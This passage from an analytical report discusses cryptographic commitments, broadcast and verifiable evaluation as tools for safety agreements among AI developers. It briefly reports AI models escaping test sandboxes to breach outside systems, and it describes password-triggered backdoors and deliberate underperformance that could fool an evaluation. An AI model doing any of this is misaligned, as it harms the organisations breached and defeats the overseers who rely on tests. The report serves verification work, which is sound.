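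Cohen and colleagues used a simple game to test whether the limit found by Hirt and Zikas was a side effect of defining security with a simulator, as some researchers had thought. The sender starts with a random bit, and the attacker wins by leaving the sender alone if the bit is 0 or by making everyone output 0 if the bit is 1. An attacker that has to decide without knowing the bit wins half the time. Cohen and colleagues proved that an attacker that can take over a majority of the parties in the middle of a round can do noticeably better against every known type of broadcast protocol, even if the protocol uses a random oracle.

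Cohen and colleagues got around the limit with time-lock puzzles, which take a known minimum time to solve. Each step of the solution depends on the one before, so even an attacker with a large data centre cannot finish much faster. The sender locks its message in a puzzle that nobody can solve before the broadcast ends. However, the puzzle has only one solution, so a simulator that doesn't know the message cannot produce a convincing fake. To satisfy the composable definition as well, they had to add a random oracle whose answers the simulator can choose.

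The puzzles also create a new problem when the broadcast runs alongside other protocols. If an honest party solves puzzles for others in another protocol, an attacker can send that party the sender's puzzle and use its computers to get the answer early. Cohen and colleagues prove that their broadcast is safe alongside protocols that limit how much work honest parties do, such as the Dolev-Strong protocol.

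### Why broadcast does not make an exchange fair

Suppose A and B have each tested their own model and want to swap results, but neither wants to reveal its failures and get nothing in return. An exchange is fair if either both parties get what they want or neither does. Broadcast ensures that everyone who receives a result receives the same one, and commitments stop A and B from changing their results, but B can still read A's results and then refuse to open its own.

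Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that two parties cannot achieve perfect fairness by exchanging messages. He studied coin flips in which a party must still output a bit if the other quits. His result also rules out fair swaps, because A and B could use one to flip a fair coin by swapping random bits and checking whether they match. If the swap failed, the honest party could toss its own coin, and the cheater would have learned nothing that could help it decide when to quit.

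Suppose A and B have a coin-flipping protocol with r rounds, and in each round A sends a message and B replies. Let aᵢ be the bit A would output if B quit after sending i messages, and let bᵢ be the bit B would output if A quit after sending i messages. The bits a₀ and b₀ are independent because each is computed without any message from the other party, so if they are fair, they match with probability 1/2. After all r rounds, aᵣ and bᵣ always match.

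Each message changes only the recipient's bit. The probability of a match rises by 1/2 over 2r messages, so at least one message raises it by 1/(4r) or more. Say that A sends this message and that it changes B's bit from bᵢ to bᵢ₊₁. Before sending it, A already knows aᵢ, which matches bᵢ₊₁ more often than it matches bᵢ. A now has two ways to cheat:

- To get a 1, A sends the message and then quits if aᵢ = 1, and quits without sending it if aᵢ = 0.
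- To get a 0, A sends the message and then quits if aᵢ = 0, and quits without sending it if aᵢ = 1.

The probabilities that these two strategies succeed add up to

1 + Pr[aᵢ = bᵢ₊₁] − Pr[aᵢ = bᵢ] ≥ 1 + 1/(4r),

so at least one of them succeeds with probability 1/2 + 1/(8r) or more. If B sends the decisive message, B can cheat in the same way. Cleve's bound also covers protocols in which a₀ and b₀ are not fair, and says that one of the parties can always bias the coin by at least

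1/(8r + 2).

With ten rounds, the bias is at least 1/82, or about 1.2 percentage points. To get it below a tenth of a percentage point, A and B need at least 125 rounds, which would take about four months at one round a day. Better encryption doesn't help, because a cheating party only has to run its own program and stop early. Moran, Naor and Segev later found a protocol whose bias is inversely proportional to the number of rounds, so nobody can improve much on Cleve's bound.

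In simple protocols, the bias is far larger. Suppose A seals a bit, B announces one, and A then opens the seal. A learns the result first and can refuse to open the seal if it dislikes the result. If B then tosses its own coin, A gets the result it wants with probability 3/4. When A and B are drawing lots to decide who runs an expensive test, they can fix this with a rule that whoever quits has to run it. Such a rule requires knowing which result the quitter wanted to avoid.

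A and B can limit the damage by taking turns revealing one result at a time. If each has 200 results, whoever quits is at most one result ahead. This works poorly if a few results matter much more than the rest, because B could leave its worst failure until last and quit before revealing it. Choosing the order at random after both have sealed their results would make this harder.

Cleve's proof assumes that a party left alone must rely on the messages it already has. Cohen and colleagues cite a protocol by Boneh and Naor that avoids the bound with time-lock puzzles. If B quits, A can still work out B's secret, slowly, by solving a puzzle. The protocol requires that neither party can solve the puzzles much faster than the other expects.

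An honest majority also makes fairness possible. If C joins and the three developers have a broadcast channel, A and B can split their results into secret shares and let all three reconstruct them. If only one developer cheats, the other two still have enough shares to finish. This is a good reason for A and B to want broadcast, even though broadcast doesn't make a two-party swap fair.

The usual answer is a trusted third party, T. A and B send their results to T, which releases them together once it has both. T has to be available, keep the results secret until release, and treat both sides equally. A rival developer would be an awkward choice because it would see both results before they were released.

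In 1997, Asokan, Schunter and Waidner proposed protocols that involve T only if something goes wrong. In a simple version, A and B first exchange their results encrypted with T's public key, then exchange them unencrypted. If B quits after reading A's results, A takes B's ciphertext to T to be decrypted. T first makes A hand over its own results and forwards them to B, in case A never sent them. A and B also need some way to check that the ciphertexts contain the right results, such as a zero-knowledge proof.

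T no longer sees the results if both developers behave well, but it could still conspire with B to decrypt A's ciphertext before B has sent anything readable. A and B could divide T's private key among several organisations, so that most of them must cooperate to decrypt anything. A and B would then rely on a majority of those organisations being honest.

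## Which assumptions of the theorems hold for AI developers

AI developers already deal with auditors, courts and governments, any of which might serve as T. Whether the two theorems limit an agreement among developers depends on who takes part, how much they trust each other, and what they can use besides messages.

### The accord and the embedded assessors

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan,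 2026) reports that in December the White House named SpaceX in place of xAI. Musk runs both and signed once, so the accord has six parties under either name.

The signatories agreed on four layers of checks. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure the models don't hack into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator should check it again. An independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

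All of this is voluntary. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The companies set the first deadlines on 3 December, after meeting the government's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting. Stan points out that the companies set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

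The accord doesn't require developers to show each other anything. Each company's auditors report to its own board, and *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes the signatories' belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Neither theorem currently limits the accord, because the signatories aren't trying to seal test plans or broadcast them. But they agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and at those meetings they could design the kind of scheme that A, B and C want.

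Two of the signatories have also let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six employees of the nonprofit evaluator METR have much the same access as its own staff. Anthropic compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks. It cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

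Broadcast protocols usually assume that everybody knows who the participants are, so developers would first have to agree on a list of participants. Existing agreements have different signatories. Microsoft did not sign the accord, but it did sign the ten Dumfries House Principles, as did Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

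### How many dishonest parties a group can tolerate

Without set-up, broadcast works if fewer than a third of the parties are dishonest, and composable commitment works if fewer than half are. Both results assume that messages arrive on time, and the commitment result also assumes that each pair of parties can communicate privately.

Two parties can always broadcast, because a single receiver has nobody to disagree with. The commitment protocols that tolerate cheating by almost half of the parties use a broadcast channel, which the group can't build if a third or more may cheat. The group then has to use weak broadcast, in which honest parties may abort, so a dishonest party may be able to stop the protocol. It still can't read the committed plan or change it.

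| Parties | Dishonest parties that broadcast tolerates | Dishonest parties that composable commitment tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 (there is only one receiver) | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, who may be able to stop the protocol |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 2, who may be able to stop the protocol |

By this count, adding a fourth developer would help A, B and C with both commitment and broadcast. Adding a fifth would help only with commitment, and adding a sixth would help with neither.

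Counting how many parties might cheat is misleading if some are more likely to collude than others. Martin Hirt and Ueli Maurer showed in 1997 that security depends on which groups might cheat together. Suppose we list every such group and assume that only one of them actually cheats. With only private pairwise channels, the parties can do both commitment and broadcast if no three groups on the list together include every party. With a broadcast channel, they can make composable commitments if no two groups together include every party.

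Suppose that among six developers, A to F, A, B and C might conspire, while D, E and F would each cheat only alone. The possible groups of cheaters are then {A, B, C}, {D}, {E} and {F}. No three of these groups include all six developers, so commitment and broadcast are both possible, even though three dishonest parties out of six would be too many according to the table. If D, E and F might also conspire with each other, the two blocs include everybody, so a developer in one bloc can't make a composable commitment to a developer in the other. The blocs are in the same position as two developers with no one else involved, and adding members to either bloc wouldn't make such a commitment possible.

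### Public channels and keys

The signatories of the accord have more than pairwise channels, since each can post a digest on its website. Like a bulletin board run by a single company, A's website could show different digests to different people, but A would risk being caught because anyone can save a copy. Print is safer because it would be very hard to give each reader a different edition of a newspaper. In 1995 a company called Surety began publishing digests of its customers' records as a notice in *The New York Times*.

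An embedded assessor could also publish the digest. Anthropic's right to redact and OpenAI's right to ask for delays should matter little, because a salted digest reveals nothing about the plan. A delay could still be a problem if the digest has to appear before training starts.

Developers also have public keys. When a browser opens a company's website, it checks a certificate in which a certificate authority vouches for the site's key. If B and C trust the authority, they have the directory that the Dolev-Strong protocol needs. Certificate authorities sometimes fail, as in 2011, when intruders at the Dutch authority DigiNotar issued themselves certificates for Google's sites. But the signatories plan to meet regularly, so they could compare keys in person. After that, the honest signatories would end up with the same digests no matter how many others cheated. The broadcast theorem therefore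 doesn't seem to limit these companies.

The commitment theorem is harder to avoid, because a directory of public keys isn't enough. Web certificates count only as such a directory for the theorem's purposes. A certificate authority usually has the applicant sign its application with the secret key, which shows that the applicant has the key, but a simulator playing the authority would not learn it.

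The fresh random strings that several institutions publish at regular intervals don't help either, because everybody shares them. Developers would need something made for the purpose, such as a reference string that no other protocol uses or a registry that checks secret keys. They don't seem to have anything like this yet, but an institution they all accept could probably create it in a few days.

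The six companies could also do without an institution. Once they have compared keys, they can broadcast, so composable commitment is possible as long as at most two of them cheat. The two-party impossibility result would matter only if three or more might conspire, or if two of the companies made an agreement between themselves without outside help.

### What counts as cheating

In both theorems, a dishonest party may do anything, but real companies have to consider lawsuits, their reputation and employees who talk to journalists. If the worst a developer did was stop answering, broadcast would be easy for any number of parties. Everyone would forward whatever they had heard, and since nobody would lie, digests from the same sender would never conflict.

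So it matters whether a developer might lie about a digest. The record suggests that companies cut corners under pressure, which is different from lying. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A company that hurries its tests might well drop an inconvenient one from its plan if nobody could tell. Sending two rivals different digests would require deliberate fraud and would gain the company less.

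The broadcast theorem still matters when developers fear getting caught, because the others can punish a cheat only if they know who it is. Without signatures, B can't tell whether A or C has lied, and neither can a court that sees only B's messages. A developer that cheats may then count on another developer getting half the blame.

A developer also counts as dishonest if an intruder controls the server that sends its messages, and the intruder could be an AI model. According to Mascellino, Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Deutscher describes an OpenAI model that bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web and then breached the AI company Hugging Face. No one has reported that any of these models forged a digest. Still, a developer that tests models'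 hacking ability has an unusual reason to plan for arbitrary behaviour by its own computers.

### What else is going on at the same time

A salted hash is enough for A unless something else depends on its digest before A opens it. This could happen quite easily. All six companies would be sealing plans for the same deadline. METR has people inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, who might talk to one company in the morning and the other in the afternoon. If the companies also draw lots to choose tests, or prove things about plans they haven't opened, the number of combinations soon becomes too large to check one at a time. (No protocol helps if an assessor simply tells B what is in A's plan.)

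Many engineers would say the salted hash is good enough here too, even though the proof that treats it as a random oracle doesn't strictly apply to a shared public function. A and B would risk a weakness that nobody knows how to exploit, but they wouldn't have to agree on a set-up.

### Two blocs with nobody between them

American and Chinese developers might want that set-up but be unable to agree on one. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (October 2026) reported that the president did not want to cooperate with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants such cooperation, has drafted a treaty under which a coalition led by the two countries would limit the scale of AI training. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*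 (2025) cites a lack of trust as a problem that the design has to deal with.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) assigns independent verification to the members of an Executive Council. Whether the council could serve as a third party depends on who sits on it. If the two governments appointed all its members and each member followed orders, the council would consist of two blocs, and the two-party theorem would apply. Including some members from countries that both sides considered neutral could help.

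The blocs might not need anyone else's help. Ivan Damgård, Jesper Buus Nielsen and Daniel Wichs proved in 2009 that two parties can have composable security if each can briefly cut the other off from the outside world. For example, A's delegation could bring a computer to an office that B runs, where the computer proves that it has a secret key. While the computer is cut off, nobody outside can react to what it sends, so a simulator can rewind the computer, as in the older proofs. The two sides then swap roles, and after that they can use their keys from anywhere.

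The locked room that failed to help A and B before only had to stop outsiders from listening. This office must also stop A's computer from getting advice from A's headquarters. The method tolerates a limited amount of leaked communication, but B would still have to be sure that A's computer contains no hidden transmitter, and A would have to be sure that nothing in B's office can read the secret key off A's computer. Two governments with capable intelligence services may find it hard to believe either.

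Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union got rid of their medium-range missiles and inspected each other's sites without a third party. The commitment theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns what two parties can achieve by exchanging messages, and inspectors can physically examine a missile. A test plan, however, is information, so B can't inspect A's plan before the opening without learning what is in it.

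### Auditors who side with their clients

The accord calls for independent auditors, but each company hires its own. Suppose A hires auditor X and B hires auditor Y. The agreement now has four parties, so the table suggests that it can tolerate one dishonest party in either task. But X may depend on A for fees and access, and Y may depend on B. If each auditor would help its client cheat, A might conspire with X, and B with Y. Together these two groups include all four parties, so adding the auditors brings A and B no closer to a composable commitment.

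The same happens with all six signatories. With an auditor for each company there are twelve parties, and commitment could tolerate five dishonest ones. But if the auditors side with their clients, three cheating developers and their auditors make six dishonest parties, which exceeds the limit. The agreement then tolerates only two dishonest developers, the same number as without auditors.

This is a pessimistic view of auditors, most of whom would presumably refuse to forge messages. METR's position at Anthropic seems better than an ordinary contractor's, since Anthropic can't veto its reports. METR also works at OpenAI, so if it were caught favouring one company, it would lose the trust of the other. A shared auditor can act as a neutral third participant if both developers believe it would side with neither. If either doubts this, they are no better off than they would be without an auditor.

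The signatories could also check each other. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Musk suggested that rival developers review frontier models before release, with the government stepping in only as a last resort. Rivals have the expertise and a motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to be lenient, because each will soon want a favourable review of its own model. After the White House meeting, Huang told reporters that the developers were "moving together as one". Huang meant this as reassurance, but a protocol that relies on an honest majority works only if most companies would stay honest if a few began to cheat.

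Commitment and broadcast protect participants from each other, so neither the theorems nor the protocols that get around them would matter if all six developers conspired. The developers could secretly agree on a lenient test plan, then commit to it and broadcast it correctly. This would harm the public, which can be protected only if someone who represents it takes part.

### A chip maker that vouches for others

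The other five signatories could use Nvidia's chips as a set-up. Some chips can produce an attestation, a signed statement about which program they ran on which data. Other developers believe the statement because the manufacturer vouches for the chip's key. But Nvidia has signed the accord as a developer of frontier models, so the company vouching for the keys would also be a party to the agreement.

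Every remedy that relies on set-up assumes that whoever creates the set-up does not help the dishonest parties. If B wants to check a claim that A made with Nvidia's chips, B has to believe that Nvidia would not sign a false statement for A. That seems plausible, since Nvidia also sells chips to A's rivals and would lose a great deal if they found out. If B wants to check a claim by Nvidia itself, the attestation gives B no more assurance than Nvidia's word. Google designs many of its own AI chips, so the same problem arises when B checks Google's claims using attestations from those chips.

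Each developer could choose its own vendor for Katz's sealed tokens, but it has less choice with AI chips because few companies make them. A thief who stole a chip manufacturer's signing keys could produce false statements for any of its customers, so one break-in could undermine several companies' claims.

### Is a trusted third party always available?

A sceptic could say that the theorems do not matter in practice, because they prove only that A and B need a third party, and companies can easily hire one. Lawyers hold documents for both sides of a merger, and banks hold the money. A software firm can leave its source code with an escrow agent, who releases it to customers if the firm goes bankrupt. A developer could likewise leave its test plan with a lawyer, bank or escrow agent.

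The parties often don't need to trust the helper much either, as with the fourth participant in the majority vote or the issuer of an augmented reference string. The sceptic seems mostly right about six American companies under one legal system, because they can find a notary and sue the notary for leaking.

The sceptic's case looks weaker if the third party is the US government. Basu describes Amodei as a bogeyman of Trump's political movement, so Anthropic may not want to leave its secret plans with the administration. Trump has also been doubtful about outsiders examining models, telling reporters, "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found a related weakness in a proposed framework for CAISI, the government's centre for AI standards, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release,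 and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline.

These problems concern the government as an evaluator, but the job described in the theorems is much easier. Keeping a sealed envelope and giving everyone the same copy of a digest takes no knowledge of AI and hardly any staff. An agency too slow to test a model by a deadline could still record a digest in seconds.

But what the third party does matters more than which one is available. An honest and competent helper that only runs an ordinary key directory does not give A and B the guarantee they want. It has to do something more specific, such as checking that each of them knows its own secret key, and both have to believe that it will favour neither. American developers can probably arrange this among themselves, but it would be much harder for an American and a Chinese developer whose governments each distrust any registry the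 other would accept.

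## Committing to a safety evaluation

With a registry and a broadcast channel, A, B and C can seal their test plans and be sure they all hold the same digests. But B still can't tell whether the score A reports after training is true. A could run the agreed test on a safer model or make up the number.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, set out what someone in B's position needs to know. The test must run on the model that A trained or deploys. The developer and the evaluator must both be able to protect their secrets, such as the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the test questions. The test must also measure what it is supposed to measure. Commitments and proofs can establish which model was tested and protect both sides' secrets, but they do almost nothing to ensure that the test is a good one.

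### The order of the steps

Suppose an auditor, X, has written 200 questions to test whether A's new model would help someone make a biological weapon. No published system seems to cover the whole process from the test plan to the score, so the order of steps below is inferred from several systems.

| Step | What becomes fixed | Who must not see it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Before training, A broadcasts its sealed test plan | Scoring rule and pass threshold | B and C, until training is over | B and C, when A opens the plan |
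| 2. After training, A commits to the model | Weights, code and settings | X, B and C | B and C, using the evidence from step 5 |
| 3. X commits to the questions | All 200 questions | A, at least until step 4 | B and C, using the evidence from step 5 |
| 4. The model answers the questions | Answers | The public, if they are dangerous | Whoever applies the scoring rule |
| 5. A publishes the score | Score, with evidence of where it came from | Nobody | B and C |

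A must commit to the model before seeing the 200 questions. Otherwise, A could train the model to refuse only those questions, and the model would pass while still helping with others like them. A must also make only one commitment. If A could commit to ten versions of the model, it could wait for the questions and then pick the version that does best on them. Broadcast helps because B, C and X all see the same commitments and can count them.

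X has to commit to the questions before the model runs because it could otherwise choose the result by selecting which questions to report. Suppose X writes 400 questions and the model gives dangerous answers to 40 of them. If X sides with A, it can report on 200 questions that leave out all 40, and the model gets a perfect score. If X works for a rival, it can report on 200 that include all 40, and a fifth of the reported answers are dangerous.

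The settings matter because the same weights can behave differently with another system prompt or an added filter. Most models also generate text partly at random. If A's model has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and A can run the test 20 times and publish the best result, the chance of at least one pass is 64%. So A should not control the random choices. X could supply the seed that determines them after A has committed to the model. B and C could also contribute to the seed in case X might side with A, but this is the kind of joint coin flip that a copied commitment can spoil.

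### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

Running a trained model is called inference. A can do this on its own computers and then prove to everyone that the committed weights produced the answers. For each question, A proves that it knows weights W and a salt r such that

c = Commit(W, r) and Model(W, question, seed) = answer,

where c is the commitment that A broadcast in step 2. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, proposed combining such proofs into a certificate that a model with fixed, private weights reaches a stated score on public questions.

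Most of a language model's work consists of adding up products of weights and inputs. The sumcheck protocol lets B check such a sum without redoing it. Suppose A claims that a sum of 2^15 products equals v. We can number the products with 15 bits and treat the weights and inputs as polynomials w and a in 15 variables, so that the claim becomes

Σ w(x) · a(x) = v, over all x in {0,1}^15.

1. A adds up the products over every variable except the first, and sends the result as a quadratic polynomial g in that variable. B checks that g(0) + g(1) = v.
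2. B picks a random number ρ. A now has to prove that the remaining sum, with the first variable set to ρ, equals g(ρ).
3. They do the same for the other 14 variables. In the end, B needs the values of w and a at only one random point. A opens the value of w from its commitment, and the value of a becomes a claim about the previous layer of the model.

If v is wrong, the correct polynomial fails B's check, so A has to send a different one. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at no more than two points, so a wrong value passes a round only if B picks one of those points. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, uses this protocol with random numbers from a set of about 2^124. A's chance of getting a wrong sum accepted through any of the 15 rounds is then at most 30/2^124, which is less than 2^(−119).

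In practice, A generates the random numbers itself by hashing everything it has sent so far, so anyone can check the proof later. Sable's set-up is therefore a hash function that behaves like a random oracle, with no trusted party. *FlashProve*-style systems, named after Anthropic's proof system of November 2026, rely on hash functions in the same way. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) also avoids a trusted party, though its benchmarks cover only some components of the model DeepSeek-V3. Other proof systems need a reference string, and whoever made the string could forge scores if they kept the trapdoor.

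Because everyone uses the same hash function, these proofs don't offer the full composable guarantee, and B can show A's proof to C. Being able to share the proof is an advantage for a safety score, because A wants everyone to believe the score.

### How fast the proofs are

Until recently, proofs of inference were too slow to be useful. In November 2025, *DiFR* (2025) cited a proving time of 803 seconds for one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, and an estimate of 18 days for an answer of 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The estimate assumes a separate proof for each token, but one proof can cover a whole text.

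For Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, Sable proves a text of 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on a single graphics processor (GPU). Its proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. A could prove its answers to all 200 questions in about five hours, for about $13 at Solberg's estimate of 6.4 cents per text.

But Sable isn't zero-knowledge. Every proof reveals a little about the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely. A would collect that many in fewer than a hundred tests of 200 questions each. Solberg therefore recommends the system only for models whose weights are already public.

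FlashProve keeps the weights secret. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with requirements on the pace of AI development. Solberg describes how the system handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses about 16 billion for each token. On one GPU, it proves about 111 tokens per second in texts of 1,024 tokens, so 200 questions of that length would take about half an hour. By default, each proof covers only the next token after the text, which is enough for a multiple-choice answer. For a longer reply, A would have to use an option that checks every token against a looser standard. According to Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026), proving takes 71 to 93 times as long per GPU as an ordinary system takes to read the same text.

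One of the six signatories, Anthropic, makes the tool that would check all of them. But Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that Anthropic has published the code, and rivals could write their own program for checking the proofs. They would then depend on Anthropic much less than they depend on Nvidia when they accept a chip's signature.

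### Which calculation the proof covers

Sable and FlashProve replace the model with a version that uses only integers, so their proofs don't apply to the model as developers normally run it. They do this because a proof needs a single correct result. Ordinary models calculate with rounded numbers, and the rounding depends on the order in which the chip adds them, so the same model can give slightly different results on different machines.

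The replacement behaves somewhat differently from the original. In Solberg's tests, the most likely next token under Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B differed from the original's 13.7% of the time. Sable's version scored 81.8% on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, compared with 83.2% for the original. A score for the integer version is only indirect evidence about A's product, unless A gives its customers the integer version too. A could feasibly do this, since Solberg's software answers 32 requests at once at 79% of the speed of a common 8-bit version.

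FlashProve-Next instead checks the original calculation at randomly chosen points. Under its default limits, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Song chose these limits to catch companies that secretly switch to a cheaper model to save money. They seem far too loose for a safety test, where changing the first few words can turn a dangerous answer into a refusal. Lowering both limits to 10% makes a proof take about 6.6 times the resources and still allows such changes.

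*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives up more certainty for speed. The prover commits to every intermediate value in the calculation, then opens the values along a path through the network. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, while an older system needed 388 seconds for a full proof. The only setup required is a hash function. But the verifier sees the weights along the path, and errors elsewhere can go unnoticed.

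In all these methods, A runs the model on its own computers, where it sees the questions and can train its next model on them. So X has to write a new test every time.

### Attestation by secure hardware

If X wants to reuse its questions, the model has to run somewhere that neither X nor A can look inside. Some processors have a protected area for this, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, which encrypts its memory so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used one to build a complete evaluation:

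1. The enclave starts a publicly known program and creates a pair of keys. The hardware signs an attestation that names the program and the public key.
2. A checks the attestation and sends its model, encrypted with the enclave's key. X then does the same with its questions and scoring program.
3. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, so that a malicious model or scoring program can't interfere with anything else. It outputs only the total score.
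4. The hardware signs the digests of the model, the questions and the scoring program together with the score. The enclave publishes this attestation in a public log.

B and C can then check that the model's digest matches the one A broadcast after training. Dangerous answers never have to leave the enclave, whereas with a proof of inference somebody usually has to read the answers to score them. A could avoid this by also proving that it applied the scoring rule correctly. If another AI model does the scoring, as in many safety tests, A would have to prove that model's calculations too.

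The set-up here is the hardware maker, Amazon. A and X trust it to keep their secrets, and B and C trust it to sign only true scores. Schnabl and colleagues point out that A and X could repeat the test on hardware from several makers, so that B could rely on whichever it trusts. But each additional enclave would increase the risk of a leak, because every enclave holds the weights and the questions, and breaking any one would expose them.

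The prototype ran the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on a CPU and produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a GPU. According to the team's price table, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on the GPU. The paper's introduction gives an overhead of 21.7 times, but this matches the price of a CPU without an enclave. The team expects an overhead of about five times on GPUs that support enclaves. As of 2025, such an enclave could not span several GPUs, which ruled out the largest models. Song adds that the method ties developers to particular chips and does not cover Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

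Scher and Thiergart consider the approach mostly solved in principle, but they doubt that today's chips would withstand a government that wanted to steal the questions or fake a score. Nvidia doesn't design its enclaves to resist advanced physical attacks, and A has the chips in its own building.

A could also let X use the weights to repeat some of the calculations and compare the results, which needs hardly any cryptography. *DiFR* proposes a way to do this that allows for slight differences between honest runs. Embedded assessors might already be able to arrange this, but B and C would have to trust X's report of the result.

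| Method | Model tested | Cost | Set-up | Who learns what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solberg's Sable | 32 billion parameters | 41 to 50 times the computing time | Hash function | A sees the questions; weights leak slowly |
| Anthropic's FlashProve | 400.7 billion parameters | 71 to 93 times the reading time | Hash function | A sees the questions |
| Song's FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion parameters | 450 seconds per proof | Hash function and an outside random seed | A sees the questions |
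| Enclave by Schnabl and colleagues | 8 billion parameters | 48 times the price per token | Hardware maker | Nobody, if the enclave holds |
| Repeating the calculation | Any | As much as the repeated part | X's honesty | X sees the weights |

For a test with secret questions, an enclave seems the better choice among American companies that trust the same hardware maker. Proofs of inference seem better for developers who can't agree on a hardware maker to trust, as long as X can keep writing new questions.

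### What a true score leaves open

Even if B has a valid proof that A's committed model gave only three dangerous answers to X's 200 questions, X may have asked the wrong questions. According to MIRI's summary, AI capabilities in 2026 are still advancing faster than evaluators' ability to test them. Some dangers appear only during long tasks in which the model uses tools, and a proof of inference covers only what the model wrote. In a test of hacking ability, for example, B would also need evidence that the simulated network responded as it should.

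The model may also be capable of more than the evaluation showed. A could train it to give dangerous answers only after a password. Without the password, the committed weights produce harmless answers, so the proof is valid. A sufficiently capable model might also underperform on purpose, without A's knowledge.

X could look for hidden abilities by training the model further and testing it again. Doing this in an enclave is harder than asking a fixed list of questions, because A and X have to agree on which programs X may run and what X may see. In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that it would be one to five years before anyone could show that evaluators had brought out a model's full ability, and said this might be impossible for sufficiently advanced AI.

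Testing a compressed copy of a model can hide some of the model's abilities, even when the developer is honest. Large models may not fit into an enclave, so Schnabl and colleagues let A submit a compressed copy for testing and deploy the full model, with an attestation that the copy was made from the full model. Their compressed copy scored 51.4% on MMLU, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model, partly because it could read less text at once. On a test of dangerous abilities, a lower score would make the deployed model look safer.

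Finally, A may deploy a different model from the one it tested. This needn't involve fraud, since developers often change a model between the outside evaluation and release. Schnabl and colleagues propose also running the deployed model in an enclave that shuts down if the model's digest doesn't match the one in the published attestation. Scher and Thiergart also suggest tamper-proof records of every change to the model, or repeating the test through the service that customers use.

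A could also prove a random sample of its everyday answers, if someone else picks the sample after A has sent the answers. If proving an answer takes 50 times as much computation as producing it, proving one answer in a thousand would add 5% to A's computation. If A used another model for 1% of its answers, a sample of 1,000 would miss all of them about once in 23,000 attempts.

None of these checks would reveal a more capable model that A used only internally. To detect one, Scher and Thiergart rely on spies, leaks, whistleblowers and staff interviews.

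## Committing to facts about a training run

B can check A's score without learning anything about how A trained the model. But the training matters too if the developers have agreed, for example, to stay below a limit on computing power or to keep X's questions out of their training data. B would then want A to commit to facts about the run while it is going on.

Training consists of many small steps. In each one, A feeds the model a batch of text, calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the model's errors (the gradient), and adjusts the weights accordingly. The program that adjusts them, the optimiser, keeps running averages from step to step. Every so often A saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights. Anyone who has a checkpoint, the optimiser's averages, the next batches and the random seeds can repeat the steps that follow and see whether they lead to the next checkpoint.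 Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so A commits to the whole run and somebody checks a few steps chosen at random.

### Merkle trees

A could broadcast the hash of each step separately, but a Merkle tree combines them into one. Suppose a run has four steps. For each step, A writes a record that contains the batch, the seeds and the weights before and after. It hashes each record with a fresh salt to get h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄, then hashes these in pairs until one value is left, the root:

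h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄), root = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄).

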